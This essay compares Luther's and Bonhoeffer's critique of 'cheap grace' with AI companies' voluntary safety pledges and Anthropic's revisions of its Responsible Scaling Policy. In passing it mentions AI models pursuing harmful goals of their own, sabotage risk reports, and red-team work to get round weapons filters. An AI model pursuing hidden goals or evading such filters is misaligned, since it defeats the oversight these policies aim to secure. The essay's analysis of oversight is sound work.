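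*The Call to Discipleship*, the book's second chapter, discusses a man in the Gospel of Luke who offers to follow Jesus but asks to say goodbye to his family first. Bonhoeffer objects that the man "retains the right to set his own conditions". The man has turned following Jesus into his own plan, which he can arrange as he sees fit and defend with good reasons. If he alone decides when his obligation starts and what may come before it, he has not really submitted to anyone.

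Bonhoeffer argues that the church lost sight of the cost of grace as Christianity spread and became part of ordinary society. Monks protested by leaving everything behind to obey Jesus strictly, and so preserved costly grace inside the church. The church honoured their way of life as the achievement of a few, which ordinary people could not be expected to copy, when it could have taken it as a rebuke to everyone else. When critics called the church worldly, it could point to the monasteries as proof that it had not forgotten the higher life, which helped to justify an easier way for everyone else.

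Melanchthon complained largely that monks took credit for a standard they did not keep. Bonhoeffer's criticism applies even if every monk was sincere and kept his vows. It is stronger in that case, because strict monks give other Christians a more convincing excuse than lax ones do. He objected to treating the monks' obedience as a special accomplishment, not to their strictness.

*On Reading Bonhoeffer's Spiritual Classic, Discipleship* gives much the same account of the monasteries' decline, and says that the church smothered a movement that had once protected it. Still, Bonhoeffer covers more than a thousand years in a few paragraphs, and he does not show that ordinary Christians would have lived more strictly without monks. The Brothers and Sisters of the Common Life, whom Grabow attacked, took the monks as a model rather than an excuse, and imitated monastic life although nobody required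 them to. When some people hold themselves to a higher standard, others may raise their own or feel excused from trying, and Bonhoeffer's chapter gives no way to predict which will happen.

### Grace as a result and grace as a presupposition

In Bonhoeffer's account, Luther entered a monastery to follow Christ completely and learned there that he could not earn God's forgiveness. His doctrine of "grace alone" came out of that struggle. When Luther returned to the world, he believed that every Christian had to meet the demands of the monastery in ordinary life, at work and at home. Bonhoeffer thought the worst possible misunderstanding of Luther was that he had excused people from obeying Jesus.

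Luther's followers made that mistake while repeating his teaching word for word. In a passage quoted by Bible Portal, Bonhoeffer says they left out "the obligation to discipleship", which Luther had always taken for granted. For Luther, grace was what a person finds after trying to obey with all his strength, but his followers assumed it before they had tried at all.

Bonhoeffer illustrates the difference with a comparison he took from the Danish philosopher Søren Kierkegaard. Faust, the scholar in Goethe's play, studies all his life and concludes that we can know nothing. A student who says the same thing on his first day at university, as a reason not to study, is deceiving himself, because he has not done the work that entitles Faust to say it. In the older English translation, Faust's remark is "the answer to a sum", while the student uses it as the initial data. In the same way, Bonhoeffer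 says, only a person who has left everything to follow Christ may claim that grace alone saves him.

When people presuppose grace, it also affects what they decide to do. Luther once told Melanchthon to "sin boldly" but to trust in Christ more boldly still. This makes some sense as comfort for a man worried about sins he cannot avoid. But if he hears it before he acts, it becomes what *On Reading Bonhoeffer's Spiritual Classic, Discipleship* calls a "preset absolution", and he can include his forgiveness in his plans. *Cheap Grace (2)* (2006) highlights Bonhoeffer's description of grace used this way as "the data for our calculations".

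Some Protestant critics have thought that Bonhoeffer revived salvation by good works, which Luther had rejected. The second chapter does say that "only the obedient believe", but it also says that only believers obey. Bonhoeffer replies that the first act of obedience earns nothing. It is an outward step that anyone can take, as Peter did when he left his fishing nets, and it puts a person in a position to learn to believe. He adds that the Catholic Church had required such a step only of monks, while the Lutheran confessions still called for a small one from everyone, to get up on Sunday and go to hear the preaching.

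### After Luther abolished the higher tier

If the medieval church used the monks to excuse everyone else, the excuse should have disappeared when the Lutheran churches abolished the separate standard for monks.

Bonhoeffer nevertheless found that the standard expected of all Christians had fallen. Lutherans were so proud of their doctrine of grace, he wrote, that they took correct doctrine as proof that their church was in good order. They baptised and absolved a whole nation without asking anything of it, and they dismissed people who tried to follow Jesus strictly as legalists or fanatics. Instead of saying that the hard commands were for monks, as a medieval Christian could, a Lutheran could accept that they applied to him and say that he had failed to keep them like everybody else and that God had already forgiven him.

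Sojka finds that Luther had opposed each of the failings on Bonhoeffer's list. Luther wanted pastors to keep openly unrepentant people away from communion until they changed their ways. He taught that confession has two parts, admitting one's sins and then receiving absolution. He also argued against preachers who wanted to speak only of Christ's kindness and leave out God's law. Lutheran churches officially accepted documents that contained these requirements, and Sojka sees Bonhoeffer as reminding Lutherans of what their own tradition taught.

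The Boston Collaborative Encyclopedia of Western Theology places the problem closer to the doctrine itself, describing cheap grace as what Lutheranism "has tended to preach" on the basis of Luther's teaching. This view has some merit, because if the law demands perfection, everyone breaks it, and a person who tries hard gets the same verdict as one who hardly tries. The Catholic minimum was lower, but a person could be caught falling below it. It is difficult to hold anyone to a standard that nobody meets, unless the church also says what it expects people to do next. Luther's rules about confession and communion set out those expectations, but the later churches neglected them.

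Bonhoeffer does not prove that abolishing the higher tier caused the decline. He does not compare Lutherans with their Catholic neighbours, and much else happened to the German churches between the 1520s and the 1930s, including long periods of state control. He was also writing during a church conflict, as a pastor who had watched most of his church give way to Hitler. But the Lutheran churches had a single standard for four hundred years and still became lax, which is enough to show that ending a two-tier system does not by itself raise the lower tier. Someone still has to apply the standard to particular people and ask them to do particular things.

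### Four charges and four tests

Luther's and Bonhoeffer's objections amount to four charges, though neither man set them out as a list. Each charge suggests a question for any institution that professes a higher standard than the one that binds it.

1. The institution relabels a duty as optional, which is what Luther accused the theologians of doing with "do not resist evil" in *Temporal Authority*. The test is whether anyone would have a right to complain if the institution left the thing undone.
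2. The bound party releases itself, which is what Bonhoeffer meant by "grace which we bestow on ourselves". The test is whether anyone outside the institution has to agree before it can drop or weaken a promise.
3. Professing the higher standard brings undeserved standing, which was Luther's complaint about the clergy and Melanchthon's about the monks. The test is whether the institution would lose the credit if it stopped keeping the standard.
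4. The higher standard excuses the lower one, which is how Bonhoeffer thought the medieval church had used its monasteries. The test is whether the institution answers complaints about its ordinary conduct by pointing to the higher standard.

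## Pledges made to governments and how far companies kept them

AI companies have made three main sets of joint safety pledges to governments: to the White House in 2023, at a summit in Seoul in 2024 and in Paris in November 2026. Whether a company has broken a pledge depends on the pledge's exact wording. Some are promises to do a particular thing, in one case by a particular date, while others are only statements that something is important.

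### The White House commitments

Seven companies made the first pledges on 21 July 2023. Ee and O’Brien, in *Putting New AI Lab Commitments in Context*, list them as Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Eight more joined that September: Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI. Apple followed in July 2024, according to Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*

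The September text, which the White House published, has eight headings, and each opens with a verb:

1. "Commit to" red-teaming, which means having testers try to make a model do harm, for instance by helping with weapons or cyberattacks.
2. "Work toward" sharing information about dangers with governments and other companies.
3. "Invest in" protecting unreleased model weights. The weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone who steals them can run the model.
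4. "Incent" outsiders to find and report flaws.
5. "Develop and deploy" ways for users to recognise AI-generated audio and images.
6. "Publicly report" what models can do, where they fall short and what they are suitable for.
7. "Prioritize" research on risks to society, such as bias and loss of privacy.
8. "Develop and deploy" advanced AI to help with society's greatest challenges.

Some of the explanations under these headings are firmer than the headings. Under the third, companies promised to limit access to model weights to staff whose work requires it, and to set up a programme for detecting insider threats. Under the sixth, they promised a report for every significant new model within the pledge's scope that they released to the public. The seventh is vague throughout, as companies only "commit generally" to things like empowering their safety teams. The eighth covers work such as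 cancer detection and defence against cyberattacks, which many of the companies had commercial reasons to do anyway.

Ee and O'Brien noticed that the companies had promised to test their models but had not explained how the results would affect whether they released them. A company could therefore find a serious danger, report it, release the model anyway and still have kept its word. The companies also did not specify when they would let the public download a model's weights.

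Where the commitments mentioned particular models, they covered only those stronger than a stated baseline. In July 2023, the baseline was the "current industry frontier", with GPT-4 and Claude 2 among the examples. In September, the White House changed it to the company's own most advanced model, which extended the commitments to more models from companies behind the leaders. A new Cohere model weaker than GPT-4, for example, would have been exempt under the July wording but was covered after the change if it was Cohere's best so far.

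Both versions exclude models already on the market. The September version also excludes any later model weaker than the company's best. If a company releases a powerful model and, six months later, a cheaper and slightly weaker one that ten times as many people use, it owes a safety report only on the first.

The commitments were to last until regulations replaced them, but the text doesn't specify which country's regulations would count, how closely they had to match the commitments, or who would decide. It also sets no deadlines. Wang and colleagues point out that the White House created no mechanism for monitoring the companies or informing the public. A later administration rescinded President Biden's executive order on AI but left the commitments in place.

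### The Seoul commitments

On 21 May 2024, the British and South Korean governments announced the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. The UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* lists sixteen companies that agreed to them. Nine had already made the White House commitments: Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, Google, IBM, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The other seven were G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute from the United Arab Emirates, Naver and Samsung from South Korea, Mistral AI from France, Zhipu from China, and xAI.

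Each company promised to publish a safety framework for severe risks before the next summit, in France in February 2025. AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) reproduces the text, which sets out what the companies agreed to do:

- assess the risks of a frontier model before deploying it and at other stages of its life
- set thresholds at which a severe risk would be intolerable unless reduced
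- explain how they would keep risks below those thresholds
- set out what they would do if a model reached one

The companies committed "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if nothing could keep the risk below the threshold. This attached a consequence to a bad enough test result, which Ee and O'Brien had found missing from the White House text.

The companies kept much discretion, however. Each sets its own thresholds, with "input from trusted actors", and judges for itself whether a model has crossed them. The phrase "as appropriate" occurs four times in the eight numbered paragraphs. Companies must also explain "how, if at all" outsiders help check that they follow their frameworks, so a company could comply by saying that outsiders play no part.

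The Seoul text also lets companies change their approach as the science develops, provided they publish the changes and their reasons. Aquinas held that releasing a person from a vow required both a good reason and someone else's decision, but the Seoul signatories can make these changes without anyone else's decision.

The commitments apply to "frontier AI", defined as general-purpose models that match or exceed the most advanced ones. A signatory that has fallen behind could therefore argue that they cover none of its models.

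### The Paris Call

The list of signatories to the Paris Call of 9 November 2026 changed within a day. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists six governments, ten companies and four civil society groups. The Dutch government's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), published on 10 November, adds Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom but omits Sakana AI. Stanciuc's *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call* (2026) reports that Google, Meta, China and the United States did not sign, although the US Treasury secretary joined the discussions.

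The verbs in the section on developers get weaker as it goes on. Developers "commit to disclose" their models' capabilities, limitations and known risks, and to set up ways to shut down models under their control, including during training and internal use. They only "acknowledge" the risk that people will remove models' safeguards, and "recognize" the importance of continuous risk management and of protecting internal researchers. On incident reporting, all signatories recognise the value of strengthening existing arrangements and of "exploring whether a cooperation mechanism would help".

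Developers also agree to support evaluation by independent experts "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk" and in line with "existing practices and arrangements". A company that already allows some outside testing could keep this promise without changing its practices.

The firmest sentence commits the signatories to "strict compliance" with safety standards that national authorities have set or recognised, under those authorities' oversight. This promise adds something only where an authority has recognised a standard without making it compulsory, since companies must already obey standards that are law and have nothing to comply with where no authority has set or recognised any.

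The declaration sets no deadlines, although it mentions the urgency of "tangible and immediate results". Stanciuc notes that it also sets no shared risk limits, and reports that the French safety group CeSIA thinks it lacks effective enforcement. It is weaker than the Seoul text in one respect, because developers promise to have a means of shutting a model down but do not say when they would use it. Seven weeks earlier, the leaders of 21 countries and the European Commission had called for mandatory testing of frontier AI (Stanciuc, 2026, *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*).

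### Scoring the White House pledges

Wang and colleagues checked the White House commitments in the most detail. They broke the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, using the original wording. The promise on model weights, for example, became three indicators: cybersecurity practices, a programme for detecting insider threats, and limits on which staff can access the weights.

The researchers then scored all 16 companies on each indicator, making 480 judgments. A company received a 1 if its own public documents showed it had done what the indicator described, and a 0 if the researchers did not find enough evidence. They counted only material companies had released by 31 December 2024, and excluded leaks, press reports and outside analysis. They used an AI search tool to help look for documents but reviewed the sources themselves.

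The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, the equivalent of 25 indicators out of 30. Apple, which had signed only about five months before the cut-off date, scored lowest, at 13%, the equivalent of four. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI safety, had the six highest scores, all at least 60%. They were OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon.

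Companies did worst on protecting model weights, averaging 17%. Eleven of the 16 scored zero. The exceptions were Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI.

A zero means that the researchers found no adequate public evidence, not that they found a company had broken its promise. Apart from the commitment on public reporting, the companies had not promised to publish proof. A company may also have good reasons not to disclose how it guards its weights, since the details could help a thief. Wang and colleagues also note that some signatories largely do not develop models, so the promise barely applied to them. The 17% is therefore better evidence of what companies disclose than of how secure their models are.

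The scores could also be too generous. Companies supplied all the evidence, and a company could earn a point by describing a practice well, without anyone inspecting the practice itself. A point also doesn't show that the pledge changed what the company did, because it might have done the same thing anyway. Wang and colleagues recommend that companies report on each commitment within a set time, such as six months, partly so that the public can tell what they changed.

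The study shows that nearly 18 months after the first pledges, an outsider could confirm only about half of what the companies had promised. This would matter less for a vow, because Aquinas thought God knew whether a person had kept it, whereas the public has to rely on evidence for the companies' pledges.

### Who met the Seoul deadline

The Seoul pledge was easier to check because each company had to publish a document by a known date. Several did so around the February 2025 summit. Wildeford, in *The promises and perils of voluntary commitments for AI safety*, wrote from Paris that Meta, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI and G42 had published frameworks and Google DeepMind had updated its own.

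METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a list kept by a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, includes frameworks from ten of the original sixteen signatories. It lists Inflection, Mistral, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu as having published none. IBM had only summarised its existing practices, and Samsung had published a framework for AI that runs on devices. Of the four companies that joined after the summit, 01.AI and MiniMax also had no framework.

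The total had not grown by the end of that year. The December version of METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) counts twelve companies with published policies, the same twelve as on the list.

The Midas Project (2025), a watchdog group, graded the frameworks themselves and was harsher. In February 2025, it found that ten of the original sixteen companies had not publicly fulfilled every part of the pledge. Six companies received an F, and Anthropic received the highest grade, a B-. The ten included Meta and xAI, which had both published something, so the group evidently required more than publication. It found the risk thresholds vague and incomplete across all the companies, including OpenAI and Microsoft, but credited OpenAI, Google and Anthropic with addressing specific dangers such as biological weapons and cyberattacks.

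The grades come from a campaigning organisation and are almost two years old, so they are a poor guide to companies' current frameworks. The complaint about thresholds still matters because the promise not to deploy a dangerous model depends on them. If a company never clearly defines an intolerable risk, nobody can show that it has released a model that poses one.

Mistral's case bears on whether a company loses credit when it doesn't keep to the standard it professes. Mistral signed the Seoul commitments but missed their deadline, and METR did not count it among the companies with a published policy in December 2025. The missed deadline may have had other consequences, but it did not keep Mistral from signing the Paris Call, which refers back to the Seoul commitments, in November 2026.

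### The dispute over Gemini 2.5 Pro

Google released its Gemini 2.5 Pro model in March 2025 without a model card, the document in which a developer describes a model and its safety tests. Google treated the release as experimental and published a card about three weeks later, which critics said lacked detail. In August, 60 British parliamentarians signed an open letter, organised by the campaign group PauseAI, accusing Google of breaking its Seoul commitments. Google said it was honouring them.

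In the White House commitments, companies promised to publish reports on significant new public releases but did not say when. In Seoul, they promised to assess a model's risks before deploying it and to be open about how they were carrying out their commitments, but they set no deadline for that disclosure. Google could therefore publish a report late by any ordinary standard without clearly breaking either promise.

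Google's critics can point to the purpose of the reports, since users should understand the known capabilities and limitations of the systems they use, according to the White House text. People used Gemini 2.5 Pro for weeks before they could read about its safety tests, and calling the release experimental did not change that. But no court or regulator was responsible for choosing between the two readings, so Google and its critics could both keep claiming to be right.

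At Britain's Bletchley Park summit in November 2023, four major developers agreed to open their systems to government testing before release. Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* cites a Politico report from April 2024 that three of the four had not yet provided this access. When the magazine asked whether voluntary commitments were enough, the British government replied that the Seoul agreements "speak for themselves".

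### What a broken pledge costs

In *Voluntary Commitments are Insufficient*, a newsletter issue published after the Seoul summit, the Center for AI Safety argues that companies can violate their safety policies "without serious repercussions". Even well-meaning companies face pressure to make a profit, and a voluntary policy gives them little protection against it. The Center accepts that such policies are useful as one safeguard among several, but thinks campaigners should put most of their effort into binding law.

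A reader with experience of voluntary commitments in other industries commented on the article that this was too simple, because a company that drops a pledge looks untrustworthy to its staff, the public and regulators. The company may also be liable for deceptive advertising if it used the pledge to promote a product, and for misleading shareholders if its shares are publicly traded. Large companies also find it hard to dismantle teams and procedures they have set up.

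Wildeford adds that negligence law can turn an optional practice into a duty, even for companies that never promised anything. Courts decide whether a company took reasonable care partly by looking at what similar companies do. Once most developers have adopted a precaution and experts consider it sound, a developer that skips it may be negligent even if no statute mentions AI.

Most of these consequences depend on how precise the promise was. A customer or shareholder who alleges deception has to show that a statement was untrue, and it is hard to prove that a company did not "work toward" sharing information or "recognize the importance" of good governance. A missed publication date is much easier to prove. Negligence claims do not require a broken promise, but they usually require that someone has already been harmed. Wildeford thinks this is a serious weakness when the harm could be catastrophic.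 Pennsylvania passed its first dam safety law after a dam collapsed in 1911 and killed 78 people, but a large enough AI disaster might leave no chance to learn from it.

Reputation also works only if people are paying attention, as Wildeford acknowledges. His example is Google, which pledged in 2018 not to develop AI for weapons or surveillance and removed that commitment in early 2025, citing competition and world politics. He allows that the change may have been justified, but Google needed no one's consent to make it.

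The Seoul deadline is the best evidence that pledges can affect what companies do. Ten of the sixteen original signatories published a framework, several of them just as the deadline arrived, which suggests that a specific promise with a deadline has some effect. But a framework is one of the easier things for a company to promise. A few people can write one in some months, whereas a company that holds back a finished model could lose its lead over its competitors. The published frameworks do not show whether companies would keep a promise to hold back a model.

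Supporters of the pledges also expected them to lead to law. In the UK government's announcement, the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio said that the Seoul commitments would "obviously have to be accompanied by other regulatory measures", and Dan Hendrycks, an adviser to xAI, said they helped lay the foundation for regulation. Wildeford compares this to aviation, where airlines adopted safety practices voluntarily before governments wrote them into law, but he doubts that AI allows as much time because it is developing much faster. In 2023, Ee and O'Brien were unsure whether the pledges would help or hinder regulation.

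There is some evidence for both outcomes. California has turned the central Seoul promise, to publish a safety framework, into a legal duty. But governments have kept collecting new pledges, which have not become steadily firmer. The Paris text came more than two years after Seoul and has no deadline and no promise to withhold a dangerous model. In December 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Nvidia and Microsoft were among the companies that agreed to ten more principles, named after Dumfries House in Scotland, where King Charles had hosted a meeting on AI. LaCasse reports in *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers* that a nonprofit, the Ditchley Foundation, drafted them.

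## How a developer writes, changes and drops its own safety commitments

The Seoul commitments let each company write its own safety framework and revise it later. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) is the fullest record of how a company has done this. Anthropic was the first developer to publish such a framework, has issued nine versions since September 2023, and keeps a public log of the changes.

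### If-then commitments

The original RSP consisted mainly of conditional promises. Anthropic named dangerous abilities that its models did not yet have, described the safeguards it would need once a model had them, and promised to stop if those safeguards were not ready. Anthropic later explained that it wanted rules for risks that did not yet exist. In 2023 language models did little more than chat, but each new ability was likely to bring new dangers.

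The policy grouped safeguards into AI Safety Levels, or ASLs. ASL-2 was the basic set and ASL-3 a stricter one for more capable models. For example, if tests showed that a new model could seriously help someone with a science degree make a biological weapon, the policy required ASL-3 safeguards, which include filters that block dangerous requests and stronger protection against theft of the model. According to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund published by the research institute GovAI, Anthropic had committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level.

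The promise to pause gave the scheme its force, because without it a company that hasn't put a required safeguard in place can carry on and add it later. Anthropic reports that the policy did change its behaviour. To meet the ASL-3 standard, the company says, it built increasingly accurate filters for content about chemical and biological weapons, and it turned on the full set of safeguards in May 2025.

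The promise was also vaguer than it looked, especially about the gravest dangers. Anthropic was most specific about the nearest dangers and left the levels above ASL-3 largely undefined, hoping to define them once it knew more.

A footnote weakened it further. In the 2023 version, Anthropic reserved the right to loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", for instance if a clearly bad actor was about to cause a global catastrophe. The second version, of October 2024, broadened this to let Anthropic lower its safeguards if any other developer had passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent protections. In return, Anthropic said it would put significant effort into persuading the US government to regulate. Williams and Freund call this an "escape clause" and conclude that all the company's commitments were conditional in principle.

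### Amendments in 2024 and 2025

When Anthropic issued the second version of its policy, it reviewed its first year under the policy and found a few lapses. It had finished one round of tests three days after the three-month deadline. Anthropic said the extra days had produced better tests, and it extended the interval to six months. In one area, it had not designed its tests to establish the safety margin the policy called for. It replaced that margin with a more general requirement, because nobody could yet measure it with confidence.

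Anthropic judged that none of these lapses posed more than minimal risk. Its reasons for then relaxing the rule are plausible, since a rushed test can miss a dangerous ability. Outsiders would also probably not have known about the three days if the company had not disclosed them. Even so, the company that broke the rule was also the one that judged the breach harmless and decided to relax the rule.

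Two smaller changes followed in 2025. In March, Anthropic dropped a commitment, which it called needlessly complex, to define the tests for each safety level by the time it had models at the level below. In May, the month it first activated ASL-3, it stopped requiring ASL-3 security to prevent sophisticated insiders from stealing models. Anthropic argued that few employees could steal a model, and that people seeking weapons were more likely to trick a public model into helping them than to use a stolen one.

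### What version 3.0 changed

Anthropic rewrote its whole scaling policy on 24 February 2026. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) separates the company's own plans, which it expects to carry out whatever its rivals do, from "more ambitious industry-wide recommendations". Anthropic promises to promote the recommendations by example and by lobbying, but says "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

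Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause from the new version of the RSP. It had previously described the RSP as "a public commitment not to train or deploy" models capable of catastrophic harm unless it could keep the risks acceptable, and Williams and Freund note that the new version omits this language. Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, considered dropping the pledge the biggest change.

Anthropic also moved stricter security into the recommendations. The old policy had a future standard, ASL-4, meant to stop states from stealing a model's weights. Anthropic now recommends roughly that level to the industry and commits itself only to maintaining ASL-3, which it already had. It gave up promises about the future, but Williams and Freund stress that it did not lower any existing protection.

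One commitment in the old policy was close to taking effect. If a model could do all the work of an entry-level researcher at Anthropic, the company would have to write an "affirmative case", a document identifying the main risks of the model pursuing harmful goals of its own and explaining how Anthropic had reduced them. On 10 February 2026, Anthropic announced that its new model, Claude Opus 4.6, had not reached this threshold, but that ruling it out was becoming "increasingly difficult".

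Two weeks later, version 3.0 removed the threshold, along with the commitment to an affirmative case, and kept only a higher threshold for AI that dramatically speeds up AI progress. Anthropic had by then published a report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6, and the new policy requires regular reports on its models, so the public still gets some of the information. But the company withdrew the duty just as it was having trouble showing that it did not yet apply.

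### One row of the table

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), the current version, lists four dangerous capabilities in a table, each with the company's own plan and its recommendation for all frontier developers. The row on automated research matters most at present because Anthropic has since said that it has reached the threshold.

There are two ways to cross this threshold. One is for Anthropic's models to become able to replace all of its research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. The other is for AI to double the speed of AI progress. In Anthropic's example, developers triple both the computing power they use and the efficiency of their methods in a normal year, a ninefold gain overall. Progress has doubled when a single year brings the 81-fold gain that would normally take two. For the doubling to count, it must also be plausible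 that automated research accounts for much of the increase, and the trend must seem likely to lead to still faster progress.

Once a developer crosses this threshold, the two columns ask for different things:

| Danger | Anthropic's own plan | Recommendation to all frontier developers |
|---|---|---|
| Theft of a model by a powerful state | Carry out ambitious "moonshot" research projects on security | Make a strong argument that theft will not make a catastrophe significantly more likely |
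| Misuse by staff | Log all critical development work and use AI to search the logs for problems | Make a strong argument that even a malicious insider with full access, up to the chief executive, would gain little help in causing a catastrophe |
| Models with harmful goals | Test models' behaviour systematically and examine their internal workings | Make a strong argument that models have no dangerous goals or are unlikely to cause a catastrophe on their own |
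| Misuse by customers | Become better at finding ways round its filters than the outsiders it pays to look for them | Make a strong argument that no user, even one backed by a leading state, becomes significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe |

Anthropic's own plan consists of activities, while the recommendations describe results. The company could complete its plan by finishing its security research, collecting every log and publishing what it found, and still fall short of the recommended standard because a foreign intelligence service could steal its model. Anthropic acknowledges the gap, writing that it expects to lead the industry in reducing these risks but cannot alone guarantee the safety of AI this advanced.

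A person can follow a Catholic counsel whatever others do. The rich young man could have sold his possessions even if his neighbours kept theirs. Anthropic makes its recommendations to everybody, but maintains that some may be impossible for one company to follow, and that acting alone on others could make the world less safe.

Anthropic has changed the definition of this threshold twice since February. In April it clarified that the threshold meant a doubling of AI progress, not of researchers' productivity. In July it added that the threshold is not crossed if AI is greatly speeding up research but other factors are slowing it, so overall progress stays level. The company said the threshold is supposed to detect AI improving itself faster and faster. Both changes narrowed the circumstances in which the stricter column applies.

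They did not postpone the threshold for long. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, reports that on 10 November 2026 Anthropic told investors in a filing for its share sale that it had met the threshold. The company based this on its rate of progress and the models it expected to build, not on observations of its current models. The day before, in a safety document on its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, it had judged that the model had not crossed the threshold, though it called this assessment uncertain. Zinner points out that both statements can be true, since one concerns a single model and the other the direction of the company's research.

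### Commitments that depend on competitors

Anthropic still promises to hold models back in some circumstances, which depend on what its rivals are doing. An appendix to the policy covers three scenarios:

- If Anthropic has built, or is about to build, a model past the automated-research threshold and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon do so, it will delay as needed until it can argue strongly that it has contained the risk of catastrophe. This lasts only while it believes it has a significant lead.
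- If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument, it will match or exceed their overall protection, and delay until it does.
- If a competitor adopts a significantly better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar or lower cost, it will make "a significant effort" to match it, but will not necessarily delay anything.

The situation that worries people most falls between the first two scenarios, when several companies are close together and at least one is careless. The appendix requires no delay in that case. Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, writes that American frontier developers are rarely more than a few months apart, so neither scenario that would require a delay seems likely. Anthropic would also judge for itself whether the evidence was clear enough, and it admits that it will often lack the information to tell.

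Williams and Freund describe the change as a new starting point. Under the old policy, Anthropic started with strict safeguards and could loosen them if competitors were lax. It now starts with weaker ones and tightens them if competitors are careful or far behind. When Anthropic has poor information about its rivals, the weaker standard therefore now stays in place instead of the strict one.

### Goals, reports and outside reviewers

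Version 3.0 replaced the pause with two kinds of document. The first is a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of safety goals, many with target dates. Anthropic says it will openly grade itself against these goals, but describes them as "not hard commitments". It may change them, though it says it will try not to make a goal easier merely because it has failed to reach it.

In February 2026 Anthropic set itself the goal of finding ways round its weapons filters at least as well as all the participants in its bug bounty, a programme that pays outsiders for finding flaws. It had "moderate confidence" of managing this by 1 January 2027. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, the company built an automated system, compared the results with bounties run between April and September, and declared the goal complete on 6 October, almost three months early. A dated goal with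 a stated comparison is easier to check than most of what companies promised at the White House, but Anthropic chose this goal, ran the comparison and judged the result itself.

The second document is the Risk Report, which Anthropic publishes every three to six months. In it the company must assess how dangerous its models are with safeguards in place, explain why the benefits justify the risk, and describe any goals it has missed. The reports also cover some models that it uses only internally. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, bases its argument about misaligned models (those that pursue goals their developer did not intend) on eight numbered claims, including that the company's models are unlikely to have strong hidden abilities. It also has a section on how the argument could be wrong.

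In a Risk Report, Anthropic can conclude that the danger is high and that it will go ahead anyway. If its case rests largely on the claim that rivals' models are just as dangerous, the report must be approved by both its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of trustees that helps keep the company to its public mission. Otherwise the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, make the decision. Williams and Freund doubt that a candid report would have the same effect as a pause. A company that stopped work would send a costly signal that it took the danger seriously, and might push governments to act. A company that published a worrying report and kept working would probably attract less notice.

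Outside reviewers provide some check because they can publish their disagreements, though they cannot block a model. Anthropic must commission a review when it heavily redacts the public version of a report on a model that it concludes has passed the automated-research threshold. The trust can request a review at other times. Reviewers cannot have a financial interest in the company, and they see a nearly complete version of the report.

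Anthropic has also allowed reviews that the policy did not strictly require. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, METR agreed that the models Anthropic had in July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the early warning threshold. Anthropic could redact non-public information from the review, and METR could disclose whether Anthropic had done so.

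Five days later, Anthropic announced that it had met the threshold. The review may have influenced that decision, but the company had already warned investors that it might reach the threshold "imminently". Whether or not it did, an independent body with access to private data had publicly contested the company's self-assessment. Nobody could do that for most of the pledges made to governments.

### Was a promise broken?

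Anthropic defends the rewrite mainly as a response to a collective action problem, in which each party does worse by acting responsibly alone. It argues that if it paused while others continued, the least careful companies would set the pace and Anthropic would lose its ability to do safety research. It concedes that this situation "has not yet arisen".

The developer gives other reasons too. The thresholds were harder to apply than it had expected. By early 2026 its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer show that the risk was low, but the tests did not show that the risk was high either. It had hoped that crossing a threshold would persuade governments to act, but the results were too uncertain to persuade anyone. The US government had meanwhile shifted its focus towards competition and growth. The later levels might also need security that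 no single company could provide. The research organisation RAND considers its highest security level, designed to stop the most capable states, "currently not possible".

Anthropic writes that it could have kept the old structure by defining the higher levels loosely enough to meet them easily. Instead, it said openly what it would not promise. This is a fair point in its favour, because the looser definitions would have been more convenient for a company that only wanted to appear to hold a high standard.

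Critics answer that people had relied on the old wording. Williams and Freund report complaints that Anthropic had let the pause look more binding than it was, and agree that the company failed to correct this impression. They add that some people think the original commitment was stronger than Anthropic now suggests. Karnofsky, in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, expected some of this anger. He writes that the company could always revise the policy and had specifically warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones. But he accepts that it was easy to get the impression of a company "binding ourselves to the mast".

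Both sides can cite the policy's text. Anthropic broke none of its terms by amending it, and a footnote about competitors already contained the exception. But the company had put the pledge in its description of the whole policy, and most people go by the description. Someone who joined or supported Anthropic because of the pledge has a reasonable complaint, even though the company followed its own procedure.

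Williams and Freund at first opposed the change but came to mildly favour it. They had never thought Anthropic was likely to pause. Keeping the pledge and then using the escape clause would have given the company a reason to play down how much danger its models added. They preferred an honest retreat to "commitments that won't be followed in practice". They still thought Anthropic could have promised more, such as minimum spending on its safety goals, and they worried that other companies would copy the weaker commitments but not the reports.

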